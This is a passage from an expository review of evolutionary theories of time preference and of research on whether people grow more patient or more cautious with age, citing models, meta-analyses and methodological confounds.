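The second birth term has one more factor of *S*/φ than the first. This is the discount factor, because a birth one period later is worth *S*/φ times as much. Part of the loss in value comes from death, since only a share *S* of people live long enough to have the later birth. The rest comes from growth, because a child born later joins a population that is φ times as large. In continuous time, the discount rate is the growth rate, ln φ, plus the death rate, −ln *S*.

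A lineage that follows this rule outgrows any other. If people expect one birth at age one and two at age two, then *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₂ is 2, and the equation gives a discount factor of 1/2, because 1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 = 1. Suppose a mutation gives its carriers 0.1 fewer births at age one. If they gain 0.1 births at age two in exchange, their lineage grows more slowly than the rest and shrinks as a share of the population. If they gain 0.2, it grows at the same rate as the rest, and if they gain 0.3, it grows faster and eventually makes up most of the population. So selection favors people who will give up one birth now only for more than two in the next period.

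The discount factor is 1/2 whether people die or not. Suppose 100 people aged one and 50 aged two have 200 children. If half of people survive each period, the next period has 100 people aged one and 50 aged two. The population stays the same size, and all the discounting comes from death. If everyone survives, the next period has 200 people aged one and 100 aged two. The population doubles each period, and all the discounting comes from growth. As long as births at each age stay the same, any fall in the death rate raises the growth rate by an equal amount, so their sum does not change.

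### What keeps the population stable

No population can double forever, so something has to change after death rates fall. If people respond by having fewer children, the discounting disappears. Suppose everyone survives both ages but expects only 1/3 of a birth at age one and 2/3 at age two. Each person then replaces herself exactly once, so the number of births stays constant. *S*, φ and the discount factor are all 1, so a birth at age two is worth as much as a birth at age one.

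Overcrowding could also kill people instead of reducing births. If it kills at every age, removing predators or disease leaves the discount factor at 1/2 in the long run, because hunger brings survival back to one half. But if it kills only newborns, the result is the same as with lower fertility. With births of 1 and 2 and no deaths after infancy, the population is stable when one newborn in three survives. An adult can then postpone a birth without the risk of dying first or falling behind a growing population.

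| What happens | Expected births at ages one and two | Population | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half survive each period | 1 and 2 | stable | 1/2 |
| Everyone survives | 1 and 2 | doubles each period | 1/2 |
| Everyone survives, with fewer births | 1/3 and 2/3 | stable | 1 |
| Only newborns die | 1 and 2 | stable | 1 |

Whether people are impatient because they die therefore depends on what limited our ancestors' numbers. If a safer environment led mainly to lower fertility or more infant deaths, adult mortality was a cause of impatience. If it led to more deaths at every age from some other cause, it would not have made people more patient.

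Chu and colleagues explain that in a crowded environment, the winning lineage is the one that can sustain the densest population, which is usually also the one that would grow fastest if it had room. But the simple rule could fail if some lineages grow quickly when food is plentiful and slowly when it is scarce.

These examples remove death only during the years when people can have children. Robson and Samuelson treat people who live on without reproducing as if they had died, because neither group adds to later generations. If nobody died at any age and the population stayed constant, there could be no births, and selection could not change preferences. A deathless lineage could evolve only while it was growing, and rapid growth also favors impatience. So a species that evolved without death would not necessarily be patient.

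### Why are measured discount rates so much higher?

The death rates of our ancestors were probably too low to explain the impatience that researchers measure. Robson and Samuelson cite estimates by Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan, based on modern hunter-gatherers, that the yearly risk of death in our evolutionary past rose from about 1 percent at age 10 to 4 percent at age 60. Average population growth must have been almost zero, because even growth of 0.1 percent a year would have doubled the population about every 700 years, or some 2,600 times in the 1.8 million years that Robson and colleagues take as the span of human evolution. Growth plus death therefore comes to between 1 and 4 percent, well below the measured discount rates of 12 to 20 percent that Robson and Samuelson cite.

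They suggest that aggregate risk, such as a famine or an epidemic that strikes many members of a population at once, could account for the gap. Its long-run effect differs from that of risk that strikes individuals independently, even when the average chance of survival is the same.

Suppose the same population, with expected births of 1 and 2, faces good and bad periods equally often. Everyone survives a good period, but only a quarter survive a bad one. The population doubles in good periods and halves in bad ones, so it does not grow in the long run. The discount factor is still 1/2, because survival divided by growth is 1/2 in both good periods (1 divided by 2) and bad ones (0.25 divided by 0.5). A disaster that kills the same share of every lineage lowers long-run growth but does not change the lineages' relative sizes. An observer who combined zero long-run growth with the average survival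 rate of 62.5 percent would expect a discount factor of 0.625, and so would underestimate people's impatience.

Something similar may have happened to humans. Robson and Samuelson note that hunter-gatherer groups today often grow by more than 2 percent a year. Our ancestors might have grown at that rate for long stretches and then lost the gains in occasional crashes. If the crashes affected all ages equally, selection would have favored a discount rate equal to the population growth rate plus the death rate in the normal years between crashes.

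Aggregate risk could plausibly have doubled the discount rate that selection favored, but it could not have raised it to 12 percent, let alone 20. Population growth of 2 percent a year and a mortality hazard of 1 to 4 percent give a discount rate of 3 to 6 percent. To reach 12 percent with a 4 percent hazard, the population would have had to grow by about 8 percent a year between crashes. If a generation lasted 25 years, every woman would have needed about seven daughters who survived to have children.

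The gap may be smaller than it looks, because experimental discount rates partly reflect doubt about whether the later payment will arrive. *Discount rate heterogeneity among older households* (Bozio, Laroque and O'Dea, 2016) estimated discount rates from household wealth and income, and found a much lower average than experiments usually do. If people's underlying rate is around 5 percent, growth, death and aggregate risk could account for nearly all of that rate.

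### Explanations of present bias

In Robson and Samuelson's basic model, people discount exponentially, so the model doesn't explain present bias. The best-known evolutionary explanations for present bias depend on the risk that a reward will become unavailable, rather than the risk of dying. For example, a rival may eat the food first, or a predator may block the way to it.

Peter Sozou's explanation, published in 1998, is that people do not know how likely a reward is to disappear. If they knew that rewards disappeared at a constant rate λ, the chance that one was still there after a delay *t* would be e^(−λ*t*), and they would discount exponentially. Suppose instead that λ differs from one reward to the next, with low rates more common than high ones. If it follows an exponential distribution with mean *k*, the average chance that a reward lasts until *t* is

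∫₀^∞ (1/*k*) e^(−λ/*k*) × e^(−λ*t*) dλ = (1/*k*) / (1/*k* + *t*) = 1/(1 + *kt*)

This hyperbolic curve arises because the riskiest rewards disappear first, so those that remain are safer on average. If half of all rewards have a 50 percent chance of disappearing each month and the other half never disappear, 75 percent are left after one month and 62.5 percent after two. The loss is 25 percent in the first month but only about 17 percent of the remaining rewards in the second.

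The same formula would apply to people who did not know their own risk of dying, with *k* as the average mortality hazard. If that average were 2 percent a year, the discount rate would start at 2 percent and take fifty years to fall to 1 percent, which is far too slow to matter over days or months. If uncertain hazards explain present bias, they must be mostly hazards of losing the reward, which someone who could not die would also face.

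Chu and colleagues credit Sozou with showing that preference reversals could evolve in this way. However, a person who learned from experience would not reverse her choice. In the earlier example, someone with a *k* of 0.5 per month prefers $80 in fourteen months to $50 in twelve. If both rewards are still available a year later, she has learned that they are fairly safe, and her *k* should fall to 0.5/7, or about 0.07. The $80 is then worth about $70 to her, so she keeps waiting. She would switch to the $50 only if she treated every delay as a new and unknown risk, perhaps because selection fixed the shape of her discounting regardless of experience.

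The economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin explain reversals by adding the chance that a reward comes early. Suppose, as a made-up example, that fruit disappears at a rate of 10 percent a day. A small patch worth 10 should ripen in 30 days and a large patch worth 20 in 40 days, but each has a 20 percent chance of ripening on some earlier day. At the start, the large patch has the higher expected value, about 1.3 against 1.0. If neither has ripened early by day 30, the small patch is worth 10 immediately. The large patch is now worth only about 7.7 because most of its chance of ripening early has passed, so an animal does better to switch. If neither patch could ripen early, the small one would be the better choice on both days.

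Robson and Samuelson instead derive present bias from aggregate risk. Their basic result assumes that disasters affect all ages equally, but an epidemic might mainly kill the old and a predator mainly the young. When shocks differ across ages in this way but are about equally variable at every age, selection favors discount rates that fall as people get older. In their three-age example, this happens because older individuals have fewer births ahead of them. But they found the opposite bias when they assumed that disasters killed newborns at rates that depended on the parent's age.

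Their version cannot explain preference reversals because the discount rate depends on a person's age, not on how far away the reward is. Suppose selection gave everyone a discount rate of 6 percent between the ages of 20 and 21 and 2 percent between 40 and 41. A woman of 20 looks present-biased because she discounts the coming year more steeply than a year two decades away. But when she reaches 40, she will discount the year to 41 at 2 percent, as she had planned, so she has no reason to change her mind. Rogers had already noticed that age-dependent discount rates do not cause reversals. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, writes that simple biological models tend to produce consistent choices over time, and that excessive impatience for immediate rewards may be a systematic error.

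Robson and Samuelson have two objections to the theories about disappearing rewards. First, Sozou, Dasgupta and Maskin assume that selection favors whoever consumes the most in total, regardless of when. An analysis of population growth shows that timing matters even if every reward is certain to arrive. Second, Robson and Samuelson think the theories don't properly separate what people want from what they can get. Dasgupta and Maskin suppose that people judge a guaranteed reward as if it carried the risks of the ancestral environment. Robson and Samuelson would rather see first how much behavior they can explain without that assumption.

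I find the first objection convincing for long delays, but over a few days population growth and death are both negligible, so total food gathered is a reasonable measure of success. The second is a sensible preference for simpler theories, but it isn't evidence against a more complex one. Theories about disappearing rewards also fit the timing better, because people discount most steeply over days and months, when the chance of losing a reward can be high, while the discount rates in Robson and Samuelson's model change over years of life.

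### How impatience should change with age

In the basic model, adults have the same discount rate throughout their lives, but real people grow up, have children and age. Chu and colleagues built a model in which an individual divides the energy from food among growing, staying alive and having offspring. They predict a U-shaped discount rate, which starts high at birth, falls until about sexual maturity and rises later in life.

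Death plays no part in the early decline in the discount rate. A child can pass on her genes only if she survives to maturity, and if she does, she would have been alive to eat extra food at either age 5 or age 8. Eating it at 5 lets her grow sooner, and a larger body or a more developed brain helps her get more food. The discount rate therefore works like the return on an investment, and it falls as further growth brings smaller gains.

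Death affects a woman's discount rate once she is an adult. Chu and colleagues calculate the adult discount rate as the mortality hazard, plus population growth, plus the rate at which the energy needed for an additional birth increases. If a woman's hazard is 2 percent, an additional birth takes 5 percent more energy than it would have a year earlier, and the population is stable, her discount rate is 7 percent. Both the hazard and the energy needed for a birth eventually rise with age, so aging leads directly to impatience. A creature whose hazard and fertility stayed constant would not become more impatient as it got older.

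Parents who feed their children flatten the U-shaped curve of discount rates by age. A hungry child cannot borrow from her adult self, but her parents can give her food that does more for her growth than it would do for them. Chu and colleagues show that if such transfers worked perfectly, the discount rate at every age would equal the rate of population growth, which is normally about zero, so animals would barely discount the future even though they die. Real transfers fall short because fathers can be unsure which children are theirs and some parents die while their children still need them.

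Rogers predicts almost the reverse for the first half of life, with children under about 13 discounting slowly, young adults discounting fastest, and older adults falling in between. He calculates that a woman of 20 should discount at 5.9 percent a year over the next five years, but at only 0.7 percent between the ages of 35 and 40. Robson and colleagues also expect young adults to be more impatient than their death rates would justify, and older adults to be less impatient than theirs would. A young parent whose income is rising will have more to give her children next year, so extra food helps them more now, while an older parent whose income is falling can help her children more with extra food later.

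The models' predictions differ so much that almost any age pattern would fit one of them. In *Differential Effects of Fundamental and Longitudinal Life History Trade-Offs on Delay Discounting*, Lu, Lu and Lu (2022) found a U-shaped relationship between age and delay discounting among 242 Chinese participants. Chu and colleagues would expect this pattern, but it does not by itself show that selection produced it.

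### Impatience as protection against threats

Impatience could also evolve for reasons unrelated to death. Levine and colleagues argue that it can protect people from threats. A person threatened with losing 10 bushels of wheat next year unless she pays today would pay up to 9 bushels if her discount factor were 0.9, but only up to 5 if it were 0.5. Anyone who knows this will demand less from an impatient person.

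They develop the idea in a game between Farmers, who invest wheat to grow more, and Sheriffs, who invest in the means to punish Farmers and then demand wheat from them. An impatient Farmer invests too little, so she ends up with less wheat if she meets no Sheriff. In one numerical case, a fully patient Farmer who meets no Sheriff ends up with 1.25 bushels, and one with a discount factor of 0.5 ends up with about 1.19. But a fully patient Sheriff would demand 0.72 bushels from the patient Farmer and only 0.18 from the impatient one. If Farmers meet Sheriffs more than about 12 percent of the time, the impatient Farmer does better on average.

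Under some conditions, the population settles into a stable mixture in which some Farmers are impatient. The Sheriffs evolve to be more patient, because patient Sheriffs invest more in punishment and collect more. This explanation works only if Sheriffs can tell which Farmers are impatient. Levine and colleagues suggest that they might judge from how a Farmer's parents behaved. Without a clue like this, Sheriffs would demand the same amount from every Farmer, and being impatient would not reduce that amount.

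### Evidence from animals and Chicago

If mortality shaped time preference, species that face more danger should generally be less patient. Robson and colleagues point out that birds face less predation than ground-dwelling mammals of a similar size. Birds put more energy into maintaining their bodies, and males often help to raise the young, which is rare among ground-dwelling mammals. Mammals that live in trees, where they are safer, also live longer than similar mammals on the ground.

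These differences fit the theory, but they do not measure patience. Even an animal with no time preference would benefit from repairing a body that is likely to last. Birds and mammals also differ in how they reproduce and find food. Male mammals cannot carry a pregnancy or produce milk, which may explain why they help less. A better test would compare how long closely related species will wait for a larger meal, accounting for body size, diet and brain size. Diet could matter because an animal that hunts by sitting still might wait longer than one that grazes, regardless of lifespan.

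The best-known human evidence is a 1997 Chicago study, cited by Robson and Samuelson, in which Margo Wilson and Martin Daly found that women in neighborhoods with higher death rates tended to have children earlier. We would expect this if danger made people discount the future more steeply. But neighborhoods with high death rates also tend to be poor, and poverty can lead to earlier births by limiting women's access to education, well-paid work and contraception. A woman who expects to gain little from waiting may have children early without being impatient.

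Even if the danger itself led to earlier births, this would not show that the women had inherited greater impatience. Selection takes many generations, but people move in and out of a city's neighborhoods within a single generation. The women might have inherited an ability to adjust to local danger, or they might have noticed how young their neighbors died and planned accordingly, as Yaari's saver would. Experiments that remind people of death can change their sense of danger without changing their income or schooling, although a brief reminder is very different from growing up in a dangerous place.

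## Do people become more patient or more cautious with age?

Older people are, if anything, slightly more patient with money than younger people, even though they have fewer years to spend it. The difference is so small that age barely predicts how steeply a person discounts. Older people also describe themselves as less willing to take risks, but they make similar choices to younger people in laboratory gambles. Age is useful for studying the effects of mortality because people lose most of their remaining life expectancy between 20 and 80, a larger change than a new clinic or a brief reminder of death could produce.

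### What the theories predict

If people favor the present because their time is short, discounting should rise with age. Psychologists usually derive this prediction from socioemotional selectivity theory. *Aging and Economic Preferences* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists it alongside more than a dozen rivals. Evolutionary accounts based on mortality and fertility mostly imply a U-shape, with the least discounting in middle age.

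Other theories imply that people become more patient with age. Older people tend to be more emotionally stable, so money worries may affect their choices less. Many have also had longer to save and need cash less today. Time seems to pass faster as people age, which could make a year's wait feel shorter. The brain's dopamine system, which helps drive people to seek rewards, also declines with age, and this may make immediate rewards less tempting. Some researchers add that older people feel more connected to their future selves.

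| Proposed cause | Discounting with age | Risk-taking with age |
|---|---|---|
| Less time left | rises | falls |
| Mortality and fertility | falls, then rises | no prediction |
| Greater emotional stability | falls, mainly among poorer people | no clear prediction |
| More savings and status | falls | falls |
| Weaker dopamine response | falls | falls |
| Faster passage of time | falls | no prediction |
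| Cognitive decline | depends on the task | depends on the task |
| Less need to impress mates | no prediction | falls |

The risk of death should matter mainly at long delays. On the two mortality curves used earlier, a 70-year-old has a 60 to 78 percent chance of living another ten years, compared with at least 98 percent for a 30-year-old. If older people act on their chances of survival, they should look less patient than young people when the delay is ten years and about equally patient when it is a month. A general shift toward present goals, by contrast, could make older people less patient at any delay.

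### Choices about money

The debate began in 1994 with Green, Fry and Myerson's *Discounting of Delayed Rewards*, in which children, young adults and older adults chose between hypothetical sums of money. Children discounted most steeply and older adults least. Bagaïni and colleagues convert the difference between the two adult groups into a correlation of −0.72 between age and discounting, which is very large for psychology. The next study in their collection, from 2002, found a correlation of +0.30 among the Tsimane', an indigenous people of the Bolivian rain forest, meaning that older people tended to discount more steeply. Later correlations have mostly been close to zero, and chance would not easily explain why the 1994 result is so different.

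In *Temporal discounting across adulthood* (2022), Seaman, Abiodun and colleagues report a preregistered meta-analysis of 37 studies with 104,737 participants. They found a correlation of −0.068 between age and discounting, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.170 to 0.035. Older people discounted slightly less, but the interval includes zero, so there may be no relationship. The result was similar whether the rewards were real or hypothetical, and whether the delays lasted days or years.

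Bagaïni and colleagues added newer studies to this collection and removed unpublished studies and those that scanned participants' brains. Using data from 115,496 people, they estimated a correlation of −0.04 between age and discounting, with an interval from −0.07 to −0.01. The correlation is statistically significant, but age is associated with less than 0.2 percent of the variation in discounting. The two meta-analyses share many studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

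A result can be statistically significant and still too small to matter, so Bagaïni and colleagues also ran an equivalence test. They chose 0.1, in either direction, as the smallest correlation they would consider important, then tested separately whether the data could rule out correlations of −0.1 or lower and of 0.1 or higher. Passing both tests means the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between −0.1 and 0.1. For discounting, even the wider 95 percent interval fits inside those limits, so the average correlation is probably trivial by this standard. Seaman and colleagues' interval extends to −0.170, so their data alone could not have ruled out a correlation that Bagaïni and colleagues would call important.

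A trivial correlation does not rule out an effect of mortality, because that effect would also be trivial on this measure. Suppose participants' ages are spread evenly from 30 to 70 and their yearly discount rates have a standard deviation (typical distance from the average) of 50 percentage points. Even on the harsher mortality curve, adding each person's yearly risk of death to their discount rate would produce a correlation with age of less than 0.02. The meta-analyses are stronger evidence against the idea that having fewer years left makes people much more impatient in general, because that should produce a clear positive correlation and the observed one is slightly negative.

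The correlation would also be close to zero if discounting fell until middle age and then rose by a similar amount, because a correlation only measures a straight-line trend. *Age Effects on Delay Discounting across the Lifespan* (2023) combined 178 estimates from 105 articles and found a U-shape, with the least discounting around age 50. The curve was steeper among people with shorter life expectancies. That fits a mortality account, although populations with shorter lives are usually poorer too. But Seaman and colleagues examined the individual answers in 12 data sets and found little support for any curve.

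The two analyses may disagree partly because they covered different ages. The one that found a U-shape included children as young as six, while Seaman and colleagues studied only adults. Much of the left side of the U comes from children's steep discounting, which has little to do with approaching death. Aging is supposed to explain the rise in discounting after 50.

Lu and colleagues' Chinese study gives only modest evidence that discounting rises in later life. Discounting fell with age among participants aged 18 to 33 (rank correlation −0.23). It rose with age among those aged 52 to 69, but the correlation (0.15) narrowly missed statistical significance. The correlation was slightly stronger (0.17) when the researchers used how old people felt physically instead of their actual age. Older people in worse health felt older and discounted more, as they might if they judged their chances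 of survival by their physical condition.

However, participants' scores on a questionnaire about their future opportunities and limitations did not predict how steeply they discounted. This makes it less likely that a conscious sense of limited time caused the rise. Participants also marked on a line how long periods of three months to five years felt. Older and younger people's marks were similar, so the study does not support the idea that how fast time seems to pass makes older people patient.

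Theorists also disagree about when the rise should begin. Lu and Wang (2025), in *A Normative Model of Delay Discounting Across the Lifespan*, simulated thousands of combinations of mortality, fertility and parenting. The turning point fell between ages 35 and 40 on average but varied widely across combinations. It came later when parents invested in their children for longer. Lu and Wang point out that a sample with a narrow age range might capture only the decline. This is a fair warning, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because its defenders can always say that a study that found no rise didn't include old enough people.

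### Richer and poorer people

In *Age, income, and the discounting of delayed and probabilistic rewards*, Wan, Myerson and colleagues (2026) think that earlier reviews found so little difference with age because they ignored income. They recruited Americans aged 20 to 80 until about 100 people in each ten-year age band had passed attention checks, for a final sample of 596. Each person made six choices at each of five delays, from one month to ten years. The delayed rewards were hypothetical amounts of $150, $2,500 and $30,000.

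When the delayed reward was $2,500 in a year, the computer first offered an immediate $1,250, half as much. If the participant preferred to wait, the immediate offer rose to $1,875. If she then took the immediate offer, the next one fell to $1,563. Each adjustment was half as large as the one before, so after six choices the offer was close to her indifference point.

Wan and colleagues scored each person by plotting the share of its value that a reward kept at each delay and measuring the area under the line. The area is 1 for someone who does not discount at all and close to 0 for someone who gives up almost any later sum to have money immediately. Unlike a hyperbolic or exponential formula, this method requires no assumptions about the shape of discounting. However, it gives the longest delays the most weight, because the stretch from three to ten years takes up 70 percent of the width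 of an ordinary linear axis.

Older participants were somewhat more patient, with a correlation of 0.13 between age and the area. Income made no clear difference to patience among those under 35. The researchers had expected this, because young adults often get help from their parents, so their own income is a poor guide to whether they are short of money. Among participants aged 35 and over, income predicted patience better (a correlation of 0.27) than age did (0.17).

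The researchers then estimated the effect of age at three levels of household income. Patience increased with age among people whose households earned less than $50,000 and among those with $50,000 to $80,000, but they found no significant effect of age above $80,000. The apparent difference between richer and poorer people was not statistically significant when tested directly (p = 0.072, compared with the usual threshold of 0.05). Only 94 of the 427 people in this part of the study had household incomes above $80,000, and just 26 of them were 65 or older, so the study could easily have missed a real effect of age in this group.

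The researchers call their explanation the buffering hypothesis. Being short of money is stressful, and stress makes people want money sooner. If older people's emotional stability protects them from some of that stress, age should affect patience most among the poor. Richer people would be fairly patient at any age because they have less of this stress.

The evidence for the role of stress is mixed. *Age-Related Differences in Delay Discounting* (Wan, Myerson and colleagues, 2024) compared people aged 35 to 50 with people aged 65 to 80. Among those with lower incomes, the older group was more patient, but this difference disappeared once the researchers statistically accounted for psychological distress. The larger 2026 study did not reproduce that result. Self-reported distress, measured with a questionnaire about anxiety and depression, fell with age but did not predict discounting, and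 accounting for it left the effect of age intact. Wan and colleagues suggest that distress may matter only when people are very short of money. A questionnaire about money worries would have been a better test than one about anxiety and depression in general.

Two other results fit the hypothesis badly. With income and other factors held constant, patience increased with age only among college graduates, although scarcity should be more common among people with less education. Wan and colleagues also cite a 2022 international comparison by Burro and colleagues titled *Patience decreases with age for the poor but not for the rich*, which is the opposite of what Wan and colleagues found. Income probably affects how patience changes with age, but it is too early to say in which direction.

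### Time, health, debts and long delays

Older people seem less willing to wait when the reward is a better use of their time. Shavit, Anderson and Carstensen (2023), in *Older Age Is Associated with Temporal Discounting of Time Use*, brought 120 people aged 22 to 96 into a laboratory to do boring tasks. Participants could replace five minutes of a boring task with a more emotionally meaningful version that day, or replace more time when they came back in six months. Older participants were less likely to wait, but age made no such difference when the same people chose between comparable sums of money.

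The risk of dying before the second visit is too small to account for this. Even at 85, the chance of dying within six months is only about 4 to 6 percent, and most participants were presumably much younger. The contrast with money is easier to understand if older people value pleasant time more but see no reason to hurry a payment. Someone who receives money in six months can still spend it whenever she likes or leave it to her family, but she cannot get back an hour spent bored today. The result comes from a brief conference report, though, and older people may have disliked the boring tasks more or doubted they would return for the second visit.

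*Adult age differences in decision making across domains* (Seaman, Gorlick and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar result from an earlier experiment, in which 92 adults aged 22 to 83 completed nine hypothetical tasks involving money, social rewards and health. Older participants discounted the social and health rewards more than younger ones did. They could be responding sensibly to a short future, with no change in time preference, because a health benefit that arrives in ten years is worth less to someone who may have only ten years left. Either way, a limited lifespan may affect choices about money least, so studies that test only money could underestimate its effect.

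Debts offer another way to test whether mortality affects discounting. A person who discounts future losses steeply would rather pay a larger bill later than a smaller one now, and someone who might die before the bill arrives has an extra reason to put it off. In *Age, income, and the discounting of delayed monetary losses*, Wan and colleagues gave 594 people such choices, but found that older participants were less inclined to postpone payment. Discounting fell between ages 35 and 65 and then stayed about the same until 80. Participants may have assumed that their families would have to pay, or may have disliked being in debt. This time, the age differences appeared only at higher incomes, so the buffering hypothesis does not extend from gains to losses.

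The effect of mortality should be clearest at long delays. In *The Effect of Delay Duration on Delay Discounting Across Adulthood*, Leverett, Garza and colleagues (2022) tested 288 people aged 25 to 84 at 12 delays. Older participants were more patient when the delay was short or moderate (up to one year, according to Pillai's 2022 summary, *Age Differences in Discounting Depend on Delay Length*). At delays of five and ten years, older and younger people discounted at similar rates.

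We would expect roughly this pattern if something else made people more patient as they aged and the risk of death gradually canceled out that effect. Leverett and colleagues suggest that older people might become less patient than younger people at delays beyond ten years, but they did not test this. Other evidence counts against the idea. Seaman and colleagues' meta-analysis found no effect of the length of the delay, and Wan and colleagues found greater patience in older people with a measure that depends mostly on delays of several years. Lu and Loeckenhoff also found shallower discounting among older people in a study with delays of up to ten years (*Age Differences in the Temporal Patterns of Self-Continuity and Temporal Discounting*, 2024).

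### Risk in the laboratory and in life

Evidence that older people are patient doesn't establish that they are cautious, because a person can be one without the other. *Delay Discounting and Risky Choice*, a meta-analysis of 26 studies, found only a small to moderate relation between preferences about delay and risk. The size of the reward also affects the two kinds of choice differently. In Wan and colleagues' studies, people were more willing to wait for large sums than for small ones but less willing to gamble on them.

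In laboratory gambles, older people are about as willing to take risks as younger people. Bagaïni and colleagues combined 193 estimates from 39,832 people and found a correlation of −0.02 between age and risk-taking (interval −0.06 to 0.02), which passed their equivalence test for a negligible effect. In gambles where people could gain money, older people took slightly less risk. That correlation was −0.06, but its interval extended to −0.11, so they could not dismiss it as trivial.

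The average may hide differences that depend on how well people learn. In *Age differences in risky choice* (2011), a meta-analysis of 29 comparisons with 4,093 participants, Mata and colleagues compared younger and older adults. The two groups usually took similar risks when the experimenter described the odds. When people had to discover the odds by trying the options, older adults learned less well.

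Poor learning can make someone look either bold or timid. Suppose a game has two decks of cards, one that pays small, steady sums and another that pays large sums with occasional heavy losses. If the risky deck loses money overall, good learners gradually abandon it, while slow learners keep drawing from it and seem to love risk. If the risky deck makes money overall, good learners move toward it and slow learners seem cautious. Mata and colleagues found that older adults took more risks than younger ones when learning led people to avoid risk, and fewer when learning led people to seek it.

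Bagaïni and colleagues analysed more studies and found no strong evidence that age matters more in tasks that require learning. But they pooled all these tasks, so opposite errors in different tasks would tend to cancel out. They also had only 44 estimates from learning tasks, compared with 147 from tasks that described the odds, and could not rule out a correlation of −0.1. The earlier explanation may still be correct for particular tasks, even though it does not produce an overall difference between young and old.

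In their second study, Wan and colleagues asked 592 people to choose between a certain sum and a stated 5, 20, 50, 80 or 95 percent chance of a larger one. The certain sum changed after each choice, as in the delay task. Older people valued the gambles slightly less, with a correlation of −0.10. From age 35, caution increased until late middle age and then changed little. This pattern was clear only among people with household incomes under $50,000, though again the direct tests for a difference between income groups were not statistically significant. People who reported more anxiety valued the gambles slightly more. In places the article reverses the directions of both the age curve and the effect of anxiety, but its reported correlations support the directions given here.

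The relation with age is clearer in questionnaires, where older people generally rate themselves as less willing to take risks. Bagaïni and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Liu and colleagues that found robust age effects in such ratings, using studies that followed the same people over time. Questionnaires and gambles apparently measure different things. Bagaïni compared many measures of risk preference in a doctoral dissertation and found that they agree poorly with one another. People rating their willingness to take risks may be thinking of motorcycles, new jobs or surgery, which are not much like a bet on a computer screen.

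A shorter remaining life does not easily explain why older people report more caution. If people simply tried to protect the years they had left, the young would have the most reason to be careful. A 1 percent chance of death means an average loss of 0.6 years for someone with 60 years left, but only 0.1 years for someone with 10. Older people have other reasons for caution. A fall that bruises a 25-year-old can break a 75-year-old's hip, and someone who loses her savings after retirement has little time to earn them back. These reasons come from aging and having fewer working years left, and they would apply even to someone who never thought about death.

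### Why young men take risks

Evolutionary psychologists argue instead that people take fewer risks as they age because the rewards shrink. Young adults compete for partners, and surviving danger can show that they are strong or skilled. The argument applies especially to men. Some men have many children and others have none, so a man can gain a lot by winning status and may lose little by failing. Suppose a young man who avoids danger can expect one child. If he competes for status instead, he has a 10 percent chance of dying childless, a 50 percent chance of winning and having three children, and a 40 percent chance of losing and having one. Competing gives him an average of 1.9 children. A settled father of 45 would gain less by winning, and his children would lose his support if he died.

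This theory predicts that risk-taking should decline more steeply with age among men than among women. Laboratory gambles provide little support for it. In Bagaïni and colleagues' meta-analysis, the relation between age and risk-taking did not significantly depend on the share of women in the sample, and Wan and colleagues found no significant difference between men and women in how caution changed with age. But people usually make these choices alone, so they have no one to show their courage to. Young men's behavior among friends or on the road would be a better test.

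Lu and colleagues found that young men discounted the future more steeply than young women, while the sexes did not clearly differ at older ages. They attribute this to young men's higher death rate, because the gap between male and female mortality is widest at around 20 to 30. However, the difference between young men and women was only just statistically significant. The cause could also run the other way, since young men's high death rate may be partly a result of reckless behavior such as fighting and driving fast.

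### Why comparing age groups can mislead

All 37 studies in Seaman and colleagues' meta-analysis were cross-sectional, meaning that they compared people of different ages at one time. In a 2025 survey, for example, every 75-year-old was born around 1950, so researchers cannot tell an effect of being 75 from an effect of growing up in the 1950s and 1960s. People who remember high inflation might distrust delayed payments all their lives, and people who saw their parents' savings grow might learn to wait.

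Following the same people for years removes the differences between generations, but the world also changes while participants age. If everyone becomes more cautious during a recession, researchers whose study spans one could mistake this for an effect of aging. They can reduce the problem by following several generations at once, but they cannot remove it, because a person's age always equals the current year minus their year of birth. To separate the effects of age, period and generation, researchers must also assume something, for example that recessions affect everyone in the same way.

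Wealth can make older people look more patient even if their preferences have not changed. Wan and colleagues measured income but not savings, debts or home ownership. More than half of their participants over 65 had household incomes below $50,000. A retired couple with that income might own their house outright, while a couple aged 40 might be paying rent and raising two children on it. The younger couple would have more use for $150 today. This could explain why patience seemed to increase with age among people with lower incomes, even if emotional stability did not change. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that wealth and financial knowledge could account for some of their results.

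Differences in cognition probably work in the opposite direction. Keidel and colleagues report correlations of about 0.17 to 0.31 between intelligence and patience in large studies, several times the average correlation with age. *Association of cognition with temporal discounting in community based older persons* found that older people with lower cognitive function discounted more steeply, even though none had dementia. Cognitive decline could therefore hide an increase in patience with another cause, or explain why discounting rises in old age in a U-shaped pattern, even if the approach of death has no effect.

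The size of this bias depends on who takes part. Older people who sign up for online studies are probably healthier and mentally sharper than average, and Lu and colleagues' older participants felt considerably younger than they were. Wan and colleagues excluded 257 of the 861 people they recruited for the delay study because they failed at least one attention check, such as choosing "Lion" when told to. Excluding them makes sense because careless answers add noise, but it may also have removed some of the people whose thinking had declined the most.

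People who reach old age are not a random sample of their generation. Those who discount the future steeply are more likely to smoke and misuse drugs, so more of them probably die early. Suppose that half of a generation discounts at 10 percent a year and half at 50 percent, and that nobody's rate changes. The average rate at age 30 is 30 percent. If 60 percent of the patient people but only 40 percent of the impatient ones live to 80, patient people make up 60 percent of the survivors and the average rate falls to 26 percent. A researcher who compared the two ages would conclude that people grow more patient, when the average fell only because more of the impatient people had died. To avoid this mistake, she would have to compare each survivor's answers at 80 with their own answers at 30.

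## Do goals change when people feel that little time is left?

People who feel that little time is left tend to choose time with those they already love over meeting someone new. Young people make the same choice when they imagine that an ending is near, and old people lose their preference for familiar company when they imagine having extra years. There is much less evidence that a short future makes people happier, and some studies have found the opposite. Old monkeys and chimpanzees also change the company they keep, though they probably don't know how long they will live, so such a change does not require awareness of death.

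Comparisons between age groups cannot isolate the effect of having little time left, because older people also differ from younger ones in health, wealth and upbringing. Experimenters can instead change how much time people feel they have left.

### How the theory works

According to socioemotional selectivity theory, which the psychologist Laura Carstensen proposed in the early 1990s, people's goals depend on how much time they feel they have left. Liao and Carstensen (2018), in *Future Time Perspective*, start from the idea that people always set goals with some span of time in mind. While the future seems open, people prepare for it by learning, exploring and meeting people who might matter later. As the future seems to shorten, they care more about goals they achieve simply by doing something, such as spending an afternoon with an old friend, and less about goals whose benefits come later.

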